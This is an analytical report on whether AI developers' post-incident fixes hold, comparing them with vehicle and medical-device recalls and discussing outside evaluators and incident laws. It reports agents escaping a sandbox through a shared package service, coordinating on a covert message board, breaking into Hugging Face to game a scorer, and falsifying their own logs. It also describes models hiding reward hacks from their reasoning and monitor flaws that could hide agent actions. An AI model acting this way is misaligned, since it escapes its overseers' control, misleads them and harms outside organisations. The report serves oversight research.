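One of the 2025 bugs surfaced when Anthropic's engineers removed an earlier workaround. They had added it in December 2024 after noticing that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper fault in the shortcut that picks the most likely words, and answers got worse. Anthropic then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

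### Rewards that could see the reasoning

A model's chain of thought helps its developers spot bad intentions only if training has not taught the model what to write there. If the reward program can read the reasoning, a model may get a higher reward by leaving out an incriminating thought than by behaving better. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from that program, but three have accidentally exposed it.

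In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out an earlier exception, in which Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Opus 4, apparently because it had not settled whether avoiding this was a priority. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic then disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of training episodes, mostly near the end of training.

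In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. Reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved computer-use tasks, office tasks and a few scientific tasks. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The large error was already present in Opus 4.6's training, so it did not arise after the small one was repaired. Anthropic did not find it when it found the small error, and the large error went on to affect Mythos Preview. The repair therefore supported a claim about the small error, but gave very little support to a claim that rewards no longer depended on the reasoning by any route. The December paragraph was not a broken promise, because it described Opus 4.5. But it shows that a developer's description of its practice provides little assurance when nobody checks whether the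 software follows it.

Redwood Research argues that checking would have taken little effort. Someone could have read 100 random samples of what the reward program received. The larger error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same sample would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing the smaller error, and finding that one with 95% confidence would have required about 30,000 samples. Redwood also suggests an automatic test for leaks of any size, in which engineers change only the chain of thought in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

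Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in a system that had grown messy, at a time when staff were producing training environments faster than they could vet them. It froze all changes to its production environments for about a month in April, rebuilt the system around an agreed specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Anthropic says the new technical measures "reduce the risk" of accidental training on the chain of thought, which is a suitably modest claim. In its August account, it reported no new case after the freeze. That is mildly encouraging, but the earlier error had gone unnoticed through the training of three models, so four months without a reported case are weak evidence unless the new checks would have caught that error.

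OpenAI's case shows that a period without known failures can be misleading. In the same critique, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently not grading its models' chain of thought during training. OpenAI then built a system to detect such grading automatically, ran it over past training runs, and found that graders had been able to read the reasoning in some of the runs for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* expresses hope that the detection system will prevent a recurrence. Such a system is a better basis for an assurance than a policy statement because it can find cases that nobody suspected. OpenAI's analysis found no clear loss in how well its monitors could read the models' reasoning, although it could not rule out subtler effects.

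Google's accident is the most informative about the possible damage. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, hacks were mentioned about as often as before, which is good evidence that the exposure caused the change.

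If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled in that run, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. A developer who judged a fix for reward hacking by reading the model's reasoning would still have seen a large improvement. Accidents of this kind therefore also weaken other assurances, including any based on what a model wrote, as Anthropic's first diagnosis in July was.

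### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI gave no public assurance in early July 2026, because the public did not yet know that anything had gone wrong. But on 7 July it restarted its cyber evaluations after a repair, which implied it thought the repair was good enough.

The problem had begun two months earlier with the package service, which agents in OpenAI's sandboxes shared for installing software. On 8 May an agent was given a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it required files from the internet and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried and failed to get out of its sandbox through the package service. Other agents later began leaving notes for each other on the service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed part of this at about the same time. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the service,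 and on 4 July their heavy use caused an outage.

On 5 and 6 July, responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. They also reported a flaw in the service to its maker. Rebuilding the service wiped the agents' message board, but OpenAI describes this as a side effect. By 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents had regained internet access through a previously unknown flaw and set up a new message board by another method. The intrusion into Hugging Face reached the company's production systems on 11 July.

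The responders had closed the known routes without understanding why agents kept looking for routes. OpenAI acknowledges that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access were "not yet understood" at that point. Some of its staff had the necessary information, from late May and from the June alert. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not realise that the board existed or understand what it meant.

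The agents had also changed. OpenAI's research model, which drove most of the later intrusion, had gone through training while the first message board and the accidental internet access were available. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model and found that, as training went on, agents probed their surroundings more and sent each other more unauthorised messages, and that training had reinforced the probing. By July the tendency was probably in the model itself, so repairing the package service would not have removed it. The restarted evaluation gave the agents the same incentive as before, because it included many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

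If the claim was only that one flaw was closed, no known evidence refutes it. But OpenAI needed the evaluations to run without reaching the internet, so it had to prevent agents from escaping through the package service by any flaw. By that standard, the failure recurred on 8 July, and it took about a day. A short, closely watched trial, with staff ready to stop it, might well have exposed the problem before the full evaluation restarted, although this is easier to see now than it was on 6 July.

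Most of this account comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request. That period began after the repair.

### Comparing the verdicts

The table divides Grok's case in two because the posts and the pictures had separate assurances.

| Case | Assurance or implied claim | Cause the developer named | What happened later | Verdict |
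|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts | May 2025: no prompt changes without review, and constant monitoring | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Antisemitic posts, 8 July 2025 | Class drawn too narrowly; monitoring late or ineffective |
| Grok's pictures | January 2026: the Grok account will not put real people into revealing clothing | Missing limits on edits | The separate app still did so that month | Largely held on the account; class drawn too narrowly |
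| ChatGPT's flattery | May 2025: tests for sycophancy, and power to block a launch | Combined changes to rewards | Lower rates in GPT-5, August 2025 | Update gone; behaviour rarer but still present |
| Claude's answers | September 2025: three bugs resolved, and better tests | Infrastructure bugs | Three faults in Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Held for infrastructure; better tests missed two new faults |
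| Anthropic's training on reasoning | December 2025: the practice is to avoid it | Misconfigurations | Errors disclosed with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview; none known after the April freeze | Practice not followed; too early to judge the new safeguards |
| OpenAI's package service | July 2026: safe enough to restart evaluations | Known flaws and exposed credentials | Agents online again on 8 July 2026 | Recurrence |

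The exact defect that the developer repaired is not known to have recurred in any of these cases. Nobody has reported a second unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt after May 2025, and the three infrastructure bugs in Claude have not reappeared. When the harm returned, it came from a related source, such as another app, another layer of the product or another flaw in the same service.

The pattern may make narrow claims look slightly more reliable than they are. Developers describe the defect themselves after the failure, often in so much detail that hardly any later failure could match it. xAI's account of an unauthorised edit at 3:15 in the morning is an extreme example. Outsiders also usually can't tell whether a new failure has the same cause as an old one unless the developer tells them.

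The fixes that held best removed something from the system. OpenAI withdrew a whole update, and Anthropic stopped using the shortcut that had dropped likely words. The promises to test more thoroughly held up less well or are hard to assess. This pattern fits the usual ranking of fixes, but six assurances are far too few to confirm it.

These cases are also too few to give a success rate and, like the aviation cases, are a biased sample. Suppose AI developers repair 100 public failures in a year and ten come back in some form. If the press links eight of those ten to the original assurance, but publishes follow-up stories on only about one in 20 of the 90 successful repairs, a reader will find eight failures and four or five successes. The apparent failure rate would be about 64%, when the true rate is 10%.

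Other biases work in the opposite direction. Some failures return without anyone noticing, as the leaked reasoning did for several models. Companies also differ in how much they publish. Three of the five cases rest mainly on the developer's own detailed account of its mistakes, and a developer that published nothing could not appear in the table. Anthropic and OpenAI account for four of the five cases, which probably reflects their size and openness as much as the quality of their repairs.

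Five assurances would be too few to estimate the failure rate reliably, even if they had been chosen at random. If three of the five had failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A useful estimate would need a much longer list of assurances, each recorded when the developer makes it, before the outcome is known, and followed for the same length of time.

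## Who can check a developer's claim

A carmaker that recalls vehicles in the United States over a safety defect must report the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA publishes these reports, so the claimed fix is on record before anyone knows whether it works.

### Regulators that return to a fix

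If problems continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a recall query without an invitation from the manufacturer. This is an investigation into whether the recall covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy works. NHTSA staff read crash reports and owners' complaints, test repaired vehicles and require the manufacturer to answer questions. If the agency finds the remedy inadequate, it can order further work.

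In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query. It cited crashes in updated cars and its own early tests, and pointed out that drivers had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off. In May it reported 20 crashes in updated cars.

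Without comparable crash rates from before and after the update, those 20 crashes do not show whether it helped. The optional setting is a clearer weakness, because inattentive drivers are probably the least likely to turn it on. The query was still open in late 2025, and the regulator had not ruled on whether the remedy was adequate. So a regulator with legal powers can take longer to judge a software fix than a developer takes to replace the software.

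Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had its fix tested faster and more publicly. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found Waymo's cars driving past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo changed its software in November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The district had counted 19 violations by late November, and said that five of them came after Waymo had told it about a software fix. The district reported more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the NTSB, which investigates air crashes and some road accidents, opened an inquiry into more than 20 cases. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of a case from that month, the car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active, and drove on after the worker wrongly answered no.

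In that case the fix was in force and the harm was the same, but a person's mistake helped cause it. The incident would disprove a claim that Waymo's cars now stop for school buses, but might not disprove one limited to the software fault. The district could detect the failure without relying on Waymo because its buses carry cameras. Organisations affected by AI agents are often less able to detect failures. Two of the first three that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

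Medical device makers have to check their own fixes. ISO 13485, an international quality standard that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote into its rules in February 2026, requires a manufacturer to determine the cause of a fault, correct it, verify that the correction has not made the device less safe, and review whether it was effective. The manufacturer must also keep records for inspectors. To review a fix for a pump that had been failing once in 1,000 uses, the manufacturer might decide in advance to count failures over the next 10,000 uses.

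The FDA also uses the term "effectiveness check" more narrowly, to mean checking whether customers received a recall notice and acted on it. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer may have to check all customers, 2% of them or none. A recall can pass this check even if the repair does not work. A good repair can also fail because some units never received it, as happened with the support plate on the DC-10 that crashed near Paris.

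### Six days inside OpenAI

No regulator has reopened an AI developer's fix in this way. The best-known outside check so far happened at OpenAI's invitation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises in July and August studying the agents that broke into Hugging Face, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied computing credits worth about $400,000.

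The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, after the failed repair of the package service. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and what OpenAI planned to change. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was also out of scope. Their work therefore provides evidence about what happened in July, but almost none about whether it could happen again.

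Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that news reports had usually described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. The investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. A fix that locked up the answers would therefore not have removed that motive.

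The investigation also shows why a checker should be able to ask for more data. The first visit was meant to be the only one, and it relied on transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. To see how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This test of completeness takes little work, and any developer could run it before handing over records.

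Even complete records can mislead. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the log of their own actions. All the cases the team found looked like small trials, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. A developer that wants its logs to count as evidence has to keep a copy that the agents cannot alter.

Wijk and colleagues had three people and six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and their readings tended to favor the agent in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They also couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI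 had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is understandable as a safety measure, but it meant that nobody could rerun the attack under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with its own models.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could say whether important material was missing, and they stated that none was, except where the text notes it. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

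Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the study had too little time and too narrow a brief, and that relying so much on AI made it incomplete. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some readers of the report also objected that the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems both before and after the chosen dates. OpenAI says the period runs from when a model first gained administrator access to the package service to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. That is a reasonable way to define the attack, but the period is poorly suited to judging the repair.

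OpenAI published a 37-page account of its own on the same day. It conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and said it had since improved its monitoring and isolation. Forlini points out that the account omits the prompt given to the agents. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. If she is right, the most important question about OpenAI's fix is whether the agents' motives have changed, and the agreement excluded that question.

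### A fuller investigation, and a patch nobody checked

METR described a broader kind of investigation the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also judge whether the planned fix would address the cause.

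METR based the proposal partly on its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information. The incidents show that the problem affects more than one company. Without a count of the tasks the agents performed, readers cannot calculate a failure rate against which to judge a fix.

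One published result comes closer to testing a safeguard. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

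This review ended with a new claim that nobody outside OpenAI had checked, although software patches fail often enough to need checking. A minimal test would be to ask the two researchers to repeat their original attempts, which would probably be quick because they already knew the system. The public cannot run this test. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose where OpenAI had redacted it.

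### New arrangements since September

On 7 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a framework for reporting misalignment found in training, testing and use. Some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough. About ten days later, OpenAI disclosed six new incidents under the framework, including cases in which models hid errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Outsiders could compare regular reports with OpenAI's claims, but OpenAI still decides which incidents to report.

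Both companies also promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic acted first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that the company could not make all its safety evidence public because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

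METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, has the lowest, in which evaluators need approval to publish. When outsiders have assessed Anthropic, it therefore helps to know which tier they were in.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi reviews the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to measure alignment. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring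 out such behaviour, that it has not happened in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo's brief is the most useful template for checking a non-recurrence claim, since it starts from statements that evidence could refute. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning.

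OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have changed considerably in a year. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. METR (2026) worked under a similar condition when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a new agreement that is less restrictive in most respects.

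| Arrangement | What outsiders could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, including its written reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Monitoring review, July and August | Code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI's redactions stayed undisclosed |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact; the investigators could say whether it mattered |
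| Anthropic and METR, from October | Most internal systems | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| OpenAI and Transluce, six weeks from December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

The last restriction in the table would have mattered in July, when an internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendency in a similar model, it could not tell the public. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than leaving them with the team under review. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

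Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

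Three safety researchers argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They had been closely involved with the August investigation, and OpenAI had recently dismissed them. thezvi reports that the ostensible reason was improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give the researchers' former colleagues a reason to be careful with assessors.

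OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It is right that there are no standards, and Anthropic had made the same point in September. But the lack of standards does not explain why the pilots fall so far short of Altman's promise, since Anthropic had already given METR much broader access without them. Still, these are first agreements, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

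*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this delay so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. But if the report appears after the fix, readers need both the original finding and a test of the fix, because otherwise they have only an untested assurance that the failure was fixed.

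### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, these reports should cover the chain of events, the model involved, an analysis of the root cause and the response. The developer updates the report until the incident is resolved and files a final version within 60 days after that. The reports should contain much of what an outside checker would want, but they go to regulators, and the code sets no test for whether the fix has worked.

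American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to identify a cause or a corrective measure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but requires similarly little information.

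Many of the events of 2026 may also fall outside California's definition. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deceiving the developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. As far as is known, the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents injured nobody.

California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce records that it has not offered to any assessor. In Europe, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. One likely dispute is whether the Act covers these events, because it exempts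 research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in July, but the research model that did most of the damage was not.

### The records a checker needs

A checker does not need everything an employee can see. Five kinds of record would settle most disputes about whether a fix worked.

| Record | What it lets a checker decide |
|---|---|
| Date and place of each fix, with evidence that it was running | Whether a later event happened despite the fix |
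| Exposure before and after the fix | Whether the failure rate fell, or only the amount of use |
| Share of known or planted failures that the monitors caught | Whether fewer reports mean fewer failures |
| Original transcripts and logs, from a copy the model cannot alter | Whether the developer's account of harm and mechanism is right |
| Access to the model, including the version that failed | Whether the failure returns when the conditions do |

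The first three are mostly numbers and dates. Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents in 60,000 runs before a fix, with monitors that caught half of them, and 2 incidents in 90,000 runs afterwards, with monitors that caught three quarters. The estimated rate fell from 4 per 10,000 runs to about 0.3, so the fix removed roughly 93% of the failures. Nobody could work out how to build the model from those six numbers, although a developer might object that run counts give some indication of how much computing power it uses. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI redacted some quantitative detail, citing intellectual property. In such a case, an assessor could confirm the calculation and publish only the percentage.

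Transcripts and model access are harder to share safely. A transcript of a successful intrusion may contain a working method of attack, and evaluators who have seen one company's training methods may later work with its rivals. Anthropic therefore keeps the six METR employees separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. In the monitoring review, the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Controls like these protect secrets without affecting what a checker may conclude. Security seldom requires letting the developer approve findings, choose the questions or conceal that something was redacted, all of which affect what a checker may conclude.

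Evaluators can also be less independent when the developer pays or chooses them. METR and Transluce decline payment from the companies for this work, but free computing and future invitations still have value. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also admits that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the company they evaluate, which will be hard to reconcile with a partnership on that scale. Funding evaluators through a levy on developers and having a regulator choose them would remove part of the conflict. An investigator could then return a year later to test the fix, even if the developer disliked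 the first report.
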